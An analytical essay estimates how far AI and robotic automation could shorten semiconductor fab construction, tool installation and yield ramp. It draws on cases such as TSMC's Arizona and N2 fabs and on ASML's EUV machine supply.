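Builders can shorten these waits with existing products. Finely ground cement and gentle heating cut a typical wait from a week to between one and three days. Some rapid-setting mixes, the kind the Samsung engineer wanted to see, can carry traffic within a few hours, which is why airports use them to repair runways overnight. These mixes cost several times as much as ordinary concrete and can set within half an hour, before a crew has finished placing them. Robots with good logistics could cope with the short setting time better than people can.

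Thick foundations are a harder problem because the reaction gives off heat. If the core gets much hotter than the surface, the concrete can crack, and a faster reaction makes this more likely. The time the heat takes to escape grows with the square of the thickness. A one-metre slab cooling from both faces loses 90% of its excess heat in about two and a half days, while a three-metre slab takes about three weeks. Since the 1930s, dam builders have dealt with this by running cold water through pipes inside the concrete, which shortens the distance the heat has to travel.

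Concrete could in principle take far longer to dry than to harden. Flooring contractors commonly allow a month for every inch of concrete before laying a floor covering that moisture would damage. By this rule, the thick floor of a fab would need years. Builders avoid the wait by sealing the surface with a coating that tolerates damp.

Factories can also cast concrete columns, beams and wall panels in advance, so that only the joints have to harden on site. A bolted steel frame can carry loads immediately, but builders can't use steel for everything, because the floor under the most sensitive tools has to be heavy and stiff enough to keep vibrations from blurring the patterns on the wafers. Still, under full automation, concrete would probably add only weeks to the critical path, and certainly less than a month per level.

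### Crowding and prefabrication

Space on site is probably a tighter limit than concrete. Building a fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, according to Exyte. Finishing construction in 13 months, working round the clock, would take an average of about 3,700 people at work at any moment. Finishing in three months would take about 16,000. If half of them worked in the 40,000-square-metre cleanroom, each would have five square metres, including the space taken up by ladders, lifts and pipes. The concrete would fill roughly 80,000 trucks, so one would have to arrive every minute and a half, day and night, for three months.

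Workers get in each other's way when several trades work in the same space at once. Vincent Murry of United Integrated Services told Nikkei Asia that at one stage in Arizona, everybody was yelling at each other to get their own part done first. Electricians, pipefitters and duct installers often need the same few metres of ceiling, and whoever goes first can block the others.

Prefabrication eases this by moving work off the site. Builders have long done 20 to 30% of the labour on a fab elsewhere, and some owners now want 50% or more, according to an engineer at Jacobs quoted in Semiconductor Engineering. Going from 25% to 50% would cut the work on site by a third. Exyte's *Tool Install on increasingly complex semiconductor projects* describes a project in Malaysia for which a team in India drew the designs and a workshop in Singapore made more than 1,000 modules. Teams in all three countries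 could work while the building was still going up.

Robots could take this much further. If factories did 80% of the labour and robots on site worked twice as fast as people, a three-month build would need about 1,600 robots on site at a time, fewer than the number of people on a Taiwanese site today. Cranes, roads and the order of assembly would then become the limit. For example, pipes can't be hung from a ceiling until the ceiling is built.

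Little published evidence shows how much time prefabrication saves. Loehl O'Brien, in *Building at High Speeds*, argues that factory-made structural parts let builders do site work in parallel rather than in sequence, without more crowding, but he gives no durations and works for a company that sells such parts. McKinsey, in *Semiconductor fabs*, also expects shorter schedules, but warns that owners have to manage many small factories, more complicated shipping and more quality checks. Prefabrication also requires the owner to settle the design early, which is difficult in a fab because tools may still be being chosen while the walls go up.

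AI could help builders overlap construction and tool installation even without robots. The American builder JE Dunn explains that the pipes and cables in a fab have to follow the layout of the tools, yet owners tend to bring in the tool installation team too late. Builders then discover missing rooms, chemicals or power supplies when the shell is nearly complete. A good AI planner could find most of these problems in a digital model, and could redraw the whole design within hours when the owner changes a tool. It could also test thousands of schedules. Better monitoring of progress and risks saved eight weeks on one fab, according to McKinsey, but that is only about 8% of a 24-month American build.

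### Getting the tools in and connected

A tool can't enter until the room is clean. According to JE Dunn, crews first close the building and bring it to "blow-down", in which fans keep the air pressure inside higher than outside so that dust can't drift in. They then run pipes and cables from the main supplies to the points where each tool will connect, following stricter cleanliness rules at each stage. Inspectors test those points, and the fab is "ready for equipment" only when both the room and the connections meet their specifications.

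Crews can prepare a lot before a tool arrives. They place pumps and other support equipment on the floor below and bring the pipes up to the tool's position. Once the tool is in place, they connect it, which the industry calls hookup, and switch on its supplies in three steps, each with its own safety sign-off:

1. Power and some gases, so that engineers can start setting up the tool.
2. Chemicals and certain other gases.
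3. The highly flammable and toxic gases.

The order of these checks protects people as well as equipment. A fully robotic fab might run some of them at the same time, but a toxic gas leak would still endanger the neighbours. Whether people or robots install the pipes, crews still have to test them for leaks, flush out air and moisture, and rinse the water system until the water is extremely pure. How long this takes depends on flow rates and on how tightly contaminants stick to the pipe walls.

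Most tools take a specialist team from their manufacturer several weeks to install, according to Hamling's *Tooling up the CHIPS Act*. 3DTested gives a figure of hours or days, but that may cover only the physical placement. If 2,000 tools take three weeks each and all have to be installed within six months, about 230 have to be under installation at once. Each tool can arrive in tens of crates. At 30 crates per tool, about 330 crates have to arrive each day in a six-month programme, and 2,000 a day in a one-month programme. JE Dunn mentions loading docks and unpacking space as early constraints, and an owner who wanted to build a fab very quickly would have to design it with far more of both.

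*Method for installation of semiconductor fabrication tools*, a patent by Chabot and Tarr, describes a way to shorten hookup. Crews install a standard connection module before the tool arrives and connect each gas and liquid supply to it once. The tool and its support equipment then need far fewer connections to the site's supplies. If every toolmaker used the same interface, robots could do most of this work with little new technology.

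Lithography machines take the longest to install. The newest generation, High-NA EUV, has optics that collect light over a wider angle, which lets it print finer patterns. Intel says 250 engineers need six months to assemble one on site, according to *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* (Tom's Hardware). If those engineers work 40-hour weeks in a single shift, the same number of robots working nonstop at the same speed could finish in about six weeks. The robots would save less time if the engineers already work in shifts, or if much of the six months is spent waiting for vacuum chambers and optics to stabilize.

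ASML used to build a whole machine before shipping it, but it took a shortcut with Intel's first High-NA machine and sent it to Oregon as separate modules that it had already tested, Tom's Hardware reported. ASML shipped it in December 2023, and by April 2024 installation was complete and calibration had started, according to Intel.

Qualification comes next. Ward and colleagues wanted suppliers to connect a tool within three days, get the first process data within a week and meet the fab's own specifications within three weeks. They also wanted proof before delivery that every tool had a process capability of at least 1.3. Process capability is the width of the permitted range divided by six standard deviations of the tool's results. If the results follow a bell curve centred in the range, a value of 1.3 means about one result in 10,000 falls outside it.

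Engineers can install and test hundreds of tools in parallel, but they can't test the complete process that way, because a test wafer has to pass through the steps in order. So a year can go by between the tools' move-in and production, even if no tool takes more than a few months.

### The empty building in Arizona

A fab's building can be finished long before its tools are due to move in, as happened with TSMC's second Arizona fab. TSMC (2022) announced in December 2022 that construction had started and that production would begin in 2026. It completed construction in April 2025, according to the Arizona Technology Council, but the tools were not due to move in until the fourth quarter of 2026, about a year and a half later.

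Some of that year and a half was probably building work. Patel and colleagues say TSMC divides construction into the shell, then the cleanroom and the mechanical and electrical systems, and finally tool hookup, so "construction complete" may refer only to the shell. But fitting out a cleanroom shouldn't take 18 months by itself, since Taiwanese builders put up a whole fab in 13.

The rest looks like a business decision. In January 2026, TSMC moved the start of production forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers asked it to hurry, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). Tools and their installation account for at least half the cost of a fab, so owners have good reason to delay them until they are sure of demand. Shells can stand empty during downturns, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Averages of past lead times therefore include deliberate waiting, so they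 overstate how long a fab takes when speed matters most.

Owners can also save time by putting up buildings before they need them. In April 2026 Wei said that TSMC was adding an N3 fab in Tainan, with volume production in the first half of 2027 (quoted by Mujtaba in *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*). That left at most 14 months, so TSMC almost certainly had a building well under way when he spoke. A company that keeps a few finished shells in reserve takes most of the construction time off the critical path of its next fab. Each shell and its services cost $4 to 6 billion of the more than $20 billion for a whole fab, but that would be small compared with the value of AI chips in a rapid takeoff.

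### Why a car plant or a data centre is not a fab

People who expect very fast construction often cite two projects. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, which Binder used as the benchmark for large factories. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while data centres typically take one to two years, according to Epoch AI.

Both projects show how fast a determined owner can work when permits, money and equipment are ready. But the 168 days in Shanghai cover only the construction of the plant. Tesla delivered the first cars at the end of December 2019, almost a year after breaking ground in January, even though it already made the same car in California. xAI's 122 days in Memphis include no foundations or frame because it moved into an existing factory. The company also used portable gas turbines to avoid waiting for a full grid connection.

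The equipment in these buildings was also much easier to install than a fab's. Colossus started with about 100,000 processors of the same kind, in servers that worked when they arrived. xAI could switch them on in batches, and a faulty server did little harm to the others. A fab has many different kinds of tool, and nearly all of them have to work before it can produce any good chips. A car plant also needs a complete line, but it can tolerate dust and errors thousands of times larger than a fab can, and workers can fix a bad car by hand. The Shanghai plant is therefore decent evidence of how long a fab's shell and ordinary services take to build, but neither project provides much evidence about the cleanroom, the pure gas and water systems, or the tools.

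### From groundbreaking to installed tools

The estimates below run from groundbreaking until crews have installed and connected the tools, and exclude qualification of the whole process. They assume that the design and permits are ready and that the tools and heavy building equipment arrive on time. The first column uses Exyte's figure of 13 months for construction in Taiwan, but the division into stages and all the other columns are rough judgements. The time for each stage includes only the part on the critical path.

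| Stage (months) | Taiwan today | Cognitive automation | Full automation | Full automation with new technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 2–3 | 2–3 | 1–1.5 | 0.5–1 |
| Frame and walls | 4 | 3–4 | 1–2 | 0.5–1 |
| Cleanroom and utilities | 6–7 | 4–6 | 2–3 | 1–1.5 |
| Tool installation after that | 4–6 | 3–5 | 2–3 | 1–1.5 |
| **Total** | **16–20** | **12–18** | **6–9.5** | **3–5** |

Under cognitive automation, the total falls to 12 to 18 months. AI removes most of the delays caused by missing information, rework and bad scheduling, but the gain in Taiwan is limited because crews there are experienced and already work around the clock. The gain would be larger in the United States, where the total is about 28 to 30 months today. Better planning might cut that to 18 to 24 months. Going lower would require many more skilled workers, or the night shifts that are normal in Taiwan.

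Full automation would bring the total to about six to nine months. Robots would work nonstop everywhere, factories would make most of the building in advance, and early-strength concrete would keep the waits between levels to a few days. Most of the remaining time is needed because the steps must happen in order. The ground has to be ready before the frame goes up, the frame before the cleanroom, and the cleanroom before the tools. Cleaning the pipes and assembling the lithography machines would then take several weeks each. The first robot-built fabs would surely involve mistakes, and a total below six months would leave almost no time to fix them.

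Three to five months seems possible with new technology, though this is much more speculative. Whole sections of cleanroom might arrive with the tools already installed and tested, and the lithography machines might calibrate themselves in days. No law of physics seems to rule this out, but it would mean building a leading-edge fab on bare ground about as fast as xAI filled an existing building with servers.

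## How wafer cycle times and yield learning limit the ramp

A new fab makes few good chips at first, even after crews have connected every tool. No two tools of the same model behave identically, so a setting that is right for one etcher may make the next cut slightly too deep. Small errors also add up, because if each of a thousand steps went right for 99.9% of chips, only 37% would survive them all. Engineers remove the errors by running wafers through the line, examining the results, adjusting the process and repeating. How long this takes depends on how many rounds they need and on the wafer cycle time, which is how long one wafer takes to pass through all the steps.

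### Wafers spend most of their time waiting

Wafers travel through a fab in lots, usually of 25, inside sealed boxes. Little's law, a result from queueing theory, connects the number of lots in the fab with the time each one takes:

lots in the fab = lots started per month × cycle time in months

Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives the example of a fab that holds 12,000 lots and starts 4,000 a month, so its cycle time is three months. This calculation, known as Little's law, applies to any steady line, so it doesn't show how much of that time is spent processing wafers. Output lags at the start of a ramp because the line has to fill first. If a fab starts 25,000 wafers a month and each takes 96 days, about 79,000 wafers have to enter the line before monthly output matches monthly starts. TSMC's inventory grew by seven days' worth in the second quarter of 2026, mainly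 because of the N2 ramp, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

Chipmakers usually measure cycle time in days per mask layer. A mask is the master pattern for a layer, and some layers need several. In 2017, Semiconductor Engineering reported an average of 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, with 0.8 at the best fabs. EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers, compares several published figures and settles on 1 to 2. At 1.2 days each, 80 layers take 96 days. That is just under the 14 to 20 weeks that the American chip industry's trade association gave for advanced wafers in 2021. (The number of layers on a leading-edge chip varies, and EUV reduces it by printing in one exposure what older machines needed several for. Eighty is a round number for illustration.)

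*A New High-Volume/Low-Mix Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hassoun, Kopp and colleagues, 2019) simulated a fab with 1,054 tools. One co-author works at Intel. The simulated tools break down about once a week and need regular maintenance, and each lot takes 5 to 10 minutes to travel from one tool to the next. In a nearly empty fab, a lot with 44 mask layers and 632 steps took 28.7 days, or 0.65 days per layer. At full load, the median lot took 2.63 times as long, or about 75 days, and more than 60% of that time was spent waiting.

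Queues get much longer as tools get busier. FabTime (2018), a company that sells software for managing cycle times, gives a rule of thumb for a single tool:

cycle time ÷ processing time ≈ 1 + V × U ÷ (1 − U)

Here U is the share of its available time that the tool is busy, and V measures how irregularly lots arrive and how much their processing times vary. With V at 0.3, each lot takes 2.7 times its processing time if the tool is busy 85% of the time, but only 1.7 times at 70%. Owners accept the long waits because idle tools are expensive. An owner in a hurry could buy about 20% more tools, run them at 70% and get the same output with much shorter waits. AI could also lower V by predicting breakdowns and scheduling lots better.

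### Priority lots

Every fab that FabTime has visited lets some lots jump the queue. Most of these "hot lots" go to the front of the line at each tool. For a few very urgent ones, operators keep the next tool idle so that the lot never waits. Fab workers call these very urgent lots ambulance lots, rocket lots or CEO lots.

In a simulation by Hassoun and colleagues, 2.5% of lots had priority, and the fastest of these took hardly any longer than they would in an empty fab. A test lot could therefore finish in about 29 days while ordinary lots took 75, so most of an ordinary lot's cycle time is beyond the minimum needed to make it.

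Even the 29 days could come down. Robert Leachman, a professor at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that a wafer may need only a minute under a lithography scanner but can't leave for 45 minutes because it has to wait for the other wafers in its lot. Smaller lots, or lines that process one wafer at a time, would avoid much of this waiting. Moving boxes of wafers between tools takes about another three of the simulated 29 days.

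A full fab can't give every lot priority, because speeding up some lots makes the others wait longer. By FabTime's formula, if 10% of lots have priority on a tool that is busy 85% of the time, the ordinary lots take about 9% longer. If 25% have priority, they take 27% longer. FabTime recommends keeping hot lots to 5–10% of the total and having at most one or two ambulance lots at once, because any more start to interfere with each other.

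A new fab starts with few wafers, so they can spend less time waiting for tools. Michael Lercel of ASML told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab with very low utilization can run at raw processing times. In practice, though, cycle times tend to be longest when a process is new, probably because tools stop more often and engineers hold lots back to examine them.

Suppose a fab needs four successive rounds of learning, and each round has to wait for a wafer with 80 layers to finish:

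| Days per layer | One pass | Four passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 96 days | 13 months |
| 0.6 | 48 days | 6 months |

The difference is seven months, but AI wouldn't save all of it because fabs already rush some lots through. FabTime lists research lots and the first wafers of a new product among them.

### How yield rises

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects fall at random on the wafer and that a single one ruins a chip. The share of good chips is then

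yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Large chips suffer much more than small ones:

| Defects per cm² | Phone chip (1 cm²) | Large AI chip (8 cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

A fab could make phone chips profitably while throwing away four out of five large AI chips. The formula underestimates the yield of large chips, since real defects cluster and designers include spare circuits that can replace broken ones. Still, it shows why a fab that makes AI chips needs either a long period of learning or very good yield from the start.

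If engineers remove a third of the defects in each round, they need four rounds to cut the defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 per square centimetre. If they could remove 55% each time, two rounds would be enough, taking about three months at 48 days per round.

In practice, fabs start new lots every day and measure them along the way, so engineers can correct a bad etch within days, before most later wafers reach that step. The trade association quoted by EmbeddedRelated says it takes around 24 weeks to perfect the process for a chip and raise its yield and volume. Each wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks, so that isn't enough time for two full passes in a row. Chipmakers must already be learning a great deal from unfinished wafers and overlapping lots, which leaves AI less to gain than the table of four passes suggests.

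### Faults that appear only at volume

Some faults are too rare to show up in a few test lots. A wafer holds about 60 large AI chips, so a lot of 25 wafers has about 1,500. If a fault affects one chip in 10,000, there is an 86% chance that no chip in the lot will have it. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, engineers need about 30,000 chips, or 20 lots.

Faults in the tools can be rarer still. Suppose a worn seal occasionally sheds particles and ruins one wafer in 5,000. A pilot line that runs 250 wafers a month would lose one wafer this way every 20 months on average, while a fab that runs 25,000 a month would lose five a month. AI might find the cause from the first ruined wafer, whereas humans might need ten, but the line would still have to run enough wafers for the fault to occur.

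Tool drift takes time to appear. As deposits build up inside a tool's chamber and parts wear down, the same settings slowly give different results. In the simulation by Hassoun and colleagues, tools get their longest maintenance about once a quarter. Until a tool has run for that long, engineers can't be certain how its wafers change shortly before and just after that maintenance. During the early ramp, robots could run blank wafers through idle tools day and night to age the tools sooner, but this gains little once the tools are busy 85% of the time.

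### What better AI could speed up

AI could probably help most with diagnosis. When a wafer fails, engineers compare its history with thousands of others, cut out samples, look at them under electron microscopes and argue about the cause. AI could do the reasoning in minutes and combine evidence from every tool and every earlier fab. Engineers would then spend less time between passes and fix more faults in each round.

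Superhuman AI could also plan better experiments. Many problems involve only part of the process, so engineers can build just that part on a test wafer. Ten wiring layers at 0.6 days each take six days, compared with 48 days for the full process. Faults that come from an interaction with the transistors below still need a more complete wafer.

Engineers can also vary the settings from wafer to wafer within a lot. Five settings that can each be high or low have 32 combinations, but 16 well-chosen wafers are enough to estimate the effect of every setting and every pair of settings. The other nine wafers in a 25-wafer lot can repeat some of the tests to show how much results vary by chance. A thousand settings have about 500,000 pairs, so no fab can test them all. AI with a good understanding of the physics could choose the few hundred that matter.

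A perfect simulation would make most of these wafers unnecessary. Software can already predict fairly well how an etch will shape a trench, and better AI would surely extend such predictions to longer sequences of steps. Contamination is much harder to predict, because a simulation can't show which seal in which tool has a scratch. In a fab that copies a proven process, such local faults are probably a large share of the remaining problems.

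Some fixes also need a new mask. In a survey cited by Semiconductor Engineering, a mask for the 10- and 7-nanometre nodes was expected to take about nine and a half days to make and ship. Newer mask writers use 262,144 beams at once, which cuts the writing time from about 30 hours to 10. So a new mask needn't add much time to a round, especially if AI prepares several versions in advance.

### Reliability tests

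Customers want to know that a chip will last for years, and nobody can wait years to find out. Engineers therefore run chips hot, often at a raised voltage as well, so that they wear out sooner. For many kinds of wear, heat speeds up ageing by a factor of

e^((E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T_use − 1 ÷ T_test))

where the temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly that kind of wear depends on heat. A typical value for E is 0.7 electronvolts. A chip at 125 °C then ages 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C, so a test of 47 days stands in for ten years. At 150 °C it takes two weeks.

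The method has three weaknesses:

- **The activation energy may be wrong.** If the true value is 0.5 instead of 0.7, the 47-day test represents less than three years of use.
- **Extreme heat can change what fails.** It can damage packaging that would never fail in normal use. It can also hide real problems, because mechanical stress in the wiring does most damage at intermediate temperatures and relaxes when the chip gets hotter.
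- **Hot chips leave less room for acceleration.** An AI chip that runs at 85 °C ages only ten times faster at 125 °C, so heat alone would need about a year to stand in for ten.

AI could learn more from each test by measuring slight changes in thousands of transistors and predicting when they will fail. It would still need real failures to check those predictions, especially for new materials.

However, a fab can ramp up production while these tests are still running, if the owner accepts the risk of having to replace the chips. In a rapid takeoff this risk would often be worth taking, because a chip that lasts only three years may be obsolete by then anyway. Most of the evidence from an original fab also applies to a copy, so the copy's owner mainly has to show that its chips are the same.

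### Copying a process and starting a new one

In July 2026, TSMC's Wei told investors that it takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, build the capacity and ramp it up, and that "there are no shortcuts." Most of that time goes into development and construction, so the figure is weak evidence about how far the ramp can shrink. It doesn't apply to a fab that copies an existing process.

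Copying works best when the new fab has the same tools, settings and materials as the old one. Engineers then know what each step should produce and only have to find where the new fab differs. Intel's policy of matching its fabs this way is called Copy Exactly, and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* suggests that TSMC's system for running several fabs as one is similar.

Suppose a fab copied from an existing one starts with 0.2 defects per square centimetre, and the first fab on a new node starts with 1. If each round of yield learning removes a third of the defects, the copy falls below 0.1 in two rounds and the new-node fab in six. If AI raises the share removed per round to 55%, the copy needs one round and the new-node fab needs three.

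A new node can have a high yield on test chips and still need a lot of improvement. TSMC reported in July 2026 that its A14 test chips had a yield close to 90% for a memory block of 256 million bits, with small-scale "risk production" due in 2027. If such a block covers a tenth of a square centimetre, the simple formula predicts a yield of 35% for a phone chip and almost zero for a large AI chip. Real chips would do better, because memory packs transistors unusually tightly and is therefore a harsh test.

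### N2 in several fabs at once

TSMC is trying a large-scale parallel ramp, with five fabs due to start ramping N2 in 2026, the node's first full year of production, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). Tom's Hardware calls them fab phases, which are sections of a larger site, and reported that three were already ramping and two were due to follow in the second half of the year.

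TSMC expects N2 to have 45% more capacity in its first year than N3 had. Tom's Hardware puts that at about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, against about 60,000 for N3 at the end of 2023. N3 had only two or three phases then, so each made 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, while N2's five phases would average about 18,000. This suggests that TSMC got its extra output by ramping more fabs rather than by ramping each fab faster. It doesn't prove that each N2 phase is ramping more slowly, because some started late in the year and the phases may differ in size.

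Sales exaggerate the difference in how fast N2 and N3 ramped, because N2 wafers cost more and demand for leading-edge chips is far stronger now. N2 brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. N3 brought in 6% in the third quarter of 2023, the same point after its own launch (TSMC, 2023). TSMC's total revenue grew from $17.3 billion to $46.7 billion between those two third quarters, so N2 earned roughly $3.7 billion and N3 about $1 billion.

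There are also some signs of faster learning. TSMC says N2's yield is improving faster than N3's did, even though N2 uses a new and more complicated type of transistor. It also says it transferred the process between teams and fabs 20% faster, and that AI cut the time to validate new tools and bring them to high-volume production by more than 20%. TSMC didn't publish the yields or the original durations. The AI result is useful evidence that present-day AI can shorten this stage, but it covers one part of the work at a very experienced company.

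Tom's Hardware suggests that several simultaneous ramps may speed up learning, because each fab adds data on defects and tools. That should be true for rare faults, which will occur five times as often across five fabs as in one. The extra data won't help engineers who are waiting for one wafer to finish before they can choose the next experiment. With parallel ramps, contamination in one fab doesn't stop the others, but a bad recipe sent to all five can spoil wafers in each before anyone notices.

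Chipmakers can already bear the cost of a ramp. TSMC expects the N2 ramp to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, or around $1.5 billion a quarter. If AI chips became far more valuable, companies could afford to start many more fabs before the first had reached a good yield.

### How short the ramp could become

The estimates below cover the time from the first test wafers in a fully equipped line until the fab reaches its planned output and yield. They exclude packaging and final testing, which can add up to six weeks. A fab using a copied process now takes about 18 to 32 months to get through this period. The first 6 to 8 months or so are what remains of the year between tool move-in and production after the tools are installed. The ramp that Wei describes takes the other 12 to 24 months.

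With present-day tools, a copied fab needs at least one pass to find problems, one to confirm the fixes and one to produce the first full volume. Two priority passes of 52 days each (80 layers at a simulated 0.65 days per layer) and one ordinary pass of 96 days take six to seven months in total. Even a ramp that goes very well would take at least this long.

| Months | Today | Cognitive automation | Full automation | Full automation with new technology |
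|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a proven process | 18–32 | 10–16 | 6–10 | 3–5 |
| First fab on a new node, after development | 25–45 | 13–23 | 9–17 | 5–8 |

Under cognitive automation, AI removes most of the time between rounds and cuts the number of rounds. The range stays well above the floor because people still maintain and repair the tools, and some tools may arrive in batches during the ramp. Under full automation, robots can install everything before the ramp begins and repair breakdowns at any hour. The owner can also add spare tools so that ordinary lots wait less, which is why the lower end reaches six months.

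New, faster tools and smaller lots might shorten each pass to 0.3 days per layer, so three passes would take about ten weeks. The rest of the three to five months allows for drift, rare faults and mistakes. Nobody has run a leading-edge line at that speed, and the new tools would introduce new faults, so the first fabs to use them would probably take longer.

For a new node, the table adds four more passes in today's case and two to four in the automated cases. If AI were no better than today's engineers at finding the causes of defects, the upper ends of the ranges for the automated cases would be more realistic.

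## Making the machines and robots that a faster build-out needs

A company can equip one fab sooner by paying to go to the front of the queue for tools, but this wouldn't work for a hundred fabs because toolmakers can't equip that many in a year. For example, suppose a fab starts 25,000 wafers a month and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, for a total of 500,000 exposures a month. ASML's current standard EUV machine can expose up to 230 wafers an hour. If it averages half that rate over a month, the fab needs six machines.

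ASML (2026) expects to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, so about five weeks of production would supply the six that the fab needs. A hundred fabs of this size would need 600 machines, which is more than nine years of production at the 2026 rate. If robots put up all hundred fab buildings in six months, most of the buildings would stand empty for years.

### ASML's output and its queue

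Forum posts sometimes give 65 as a quarterly total, and the Samsung engineer's essay contains both versions. The confusion probably comes from ASML's quarterly count of new lithography machines, which includes older types that print with deep ultraviolet light. ASML sold 67 new machines of all types in the second quarter of 2025 and 66 in the third (ASML, 2025).

ASML has quickly raised its production plans for EUV machines. In April 2026, ASML (2026) expected to make at least 60 standard EUV machines that year and at least 80 in 2027. By July it expected about 65 and 85, and was looking into about 110 for 2028. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors the company could reach these numbers in its existing cleanrooms, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). In October he said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would still fall short of demand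 and that ASML was looking for ways to add more, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). The company had started building a second large campus in Eindhoven the month before.

Going from 65 machines a year to 110 in two years, without any superhuman AI, means doubling output about every 2.6 years. The Samsung engineer wrote that they would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from 65 to more than 200 a year within two years. Ordinary demand may already raise output to more than half of 200, so AI might not have to account for the whole threefold increase.

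Newer machines are also faster. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, told investors that 30% more machines in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines. ASML is replacing a model that exposes 160 wafers an hour with one that exposes 230. Chip output won't rise by as much, because newer nodes need more EUV exposures per wafer. Memory makers also buy a large share of the machines. They accounted for 49% of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026, and AI processors need memory chips too.

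The delivery time for a machine includes the wait in the queue and the time to manufacture it. By July 2026, ASML (2026) had orders for nearly all the EUV machines it planned to make in 2027, so a new customer without priority would wait until 2028. By October, some customers wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030. The Samsung engineer puts the time from order to delivery at 12 to 18 months, including four to five months for assembly.

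Little's law gives a rough idea of how much ASML could increase output. If it makes 65 machines a year and each spends four and a half months in assembly, about 24 are in assembly at any time. To make 110 a year in the same number of bays, ASML would have to cut assembly to under three months. It could also fit in more bays, or ship machines in modules and finish them at the fab, as it did for Intel. Final assembly seems to have a lot of slack, and robots working around the clock could probably increase output further.

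AI could also get more out of machines that chipmakers already own. ASML sells upgrades that make these machines faster, and many are mainly software and need little downtime. Fabs had roughly 300 EUV machines at the end of 2025. Making each one 10% faster would add as much capacity as 30 average machines, or nearly half a year of ASML's EUV production. Larger gains need new hardware. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source that would make 330 wafers an hour possible, but it doesn't expect to reach that speed until 2031.

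### The parts inside an EUV machine

ASML buys most of the parts for its machines from other companies. It had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, and some of the parts that are hardest to make have only one supplier.

The light starts with a laser from the German company Trumpf, which hits tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. The tin turns into a plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum, and mirrors have to do the work of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of it. If the light bounces 11 times on its way to the wafer, counting the mask, the share that arrives is

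0.70^11 ≈ 2%

This is why the laser has to be so powerful and why small improvements to the mirrors help so much. If each surface reflected 71% of the light, the wafer would get 17% more.

The German company Zeiss makes all the mirrors. Each mirror starts as a block of glass that barely expands when heated. The block has to cool slowly, or stresses inside it will bend the finished mirror. Zeiss then polishes the surface, measures it, removes a few atoms' thickness where it is too high, and measures again. The shape has to be right to well under a nanometre. Finally, Zeiss coats the mirror with dozens of pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each a few nanometres thick.

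Polishing goes in rounds, like yield learning in a fab. Each correction depends on the last measurement, and the mirror has to reach a stable temperature before anyone can measure it accurately. A thousand robots couldn't finish one mirror much sooner than a few could, but they could work on many mirrors at once if they had enough polishing and measuring stations.

Two platforms, called stages, carry the wafer and the mask. They float on magnetic fields, speed up and stop several times a second, and have to stay synchronised to about a nanometre. Vibration in one part disturbs the others, so engineers have to calibrate the stages as a complete system.

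These suppliers get their polishing machines, coating chambers and measuring instruments from other companies. Those companies often build only a few of each model, partly by hand. A measuring instrument has to be more accurate than the part it checks, so its maker needs an even more accurate reference to check the instrument against.

| Link in the chain | Why it is slow | What could speed it up |
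|---|---|---|
| Mirror glass | It has to cool slowly | More furnaces, thinner blocks |
| Mirror polishing and coating | Repeated rounds of measuring and correcting | More stations; better predictions, so that fewer rounds are enough |
| Light source | Tin dirties the optics, and some faults appear only after long runs | Faster diagnosis, many test runs at once |
| Stages | Thousands of parts that affect each other | Work around the clock, automatic calibration |
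| Polishing machines and measuring instruments | Few makers, small batches, hand adjustment | Standard designs, series production |

Polishing and measuring the mirrors is probably the slowest step, because each round takes a long time and hardly anyone makes the equipment. ASML depends on Zeiss for these optics, and Dassen said that production of the older EUV model will end when the last sets of its optics run out. ASML had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion by the end of 2025, partly to pay for more production capacity.

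EUV machines are only a few of a fab's 2,000 tools, and most layers still need deep ultraviolet machines. ASML expects to make about 130 of the most advanced kind in 2026, no more than in 2025. Demand for them dropped during 2025, and production took time to recover. ASML plans to raise output of these machines by 30% in 2027 as well. Many other toolmakers would need to expand at the same rate, but most of their products are easier to make than an EUV machine.

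### How robots could build up the supply chain

If robots are to build many more fabs, they first have to help make the tools, and before that the machines that make the tools. Engineers call this kind of process bootstrapping. Forethought points out that a single robot probably won't be able to copy itself. Instead, a whole network of factories would make parts for one another's machines, and only the network as a whole could reproduce. For chips, the sequence might look like this:

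1. **AI directs the people in existing plants.** It plans their work, watches for mistakes and gives advice through an earpiece. The plants need extra parts and materials from outside, but no new machines.
2. **Robots join them.** A plant that runs 80 hours a week could run for nearly all 168. The robots have to come from outside, along with their motors, gears, batteries and chips. Many motors need rare-earth magnets, which mostly come from China.
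3. **Robots build more tool plants.** These need polishing machines, measuring instruments, vacuum chambers and mirror glass from existing makers, who have to expand as well.
4. **The tool plants equip more fabs.** The fabs also need silicon wafers, masks, very pure chemicals and a great deal of electricity.
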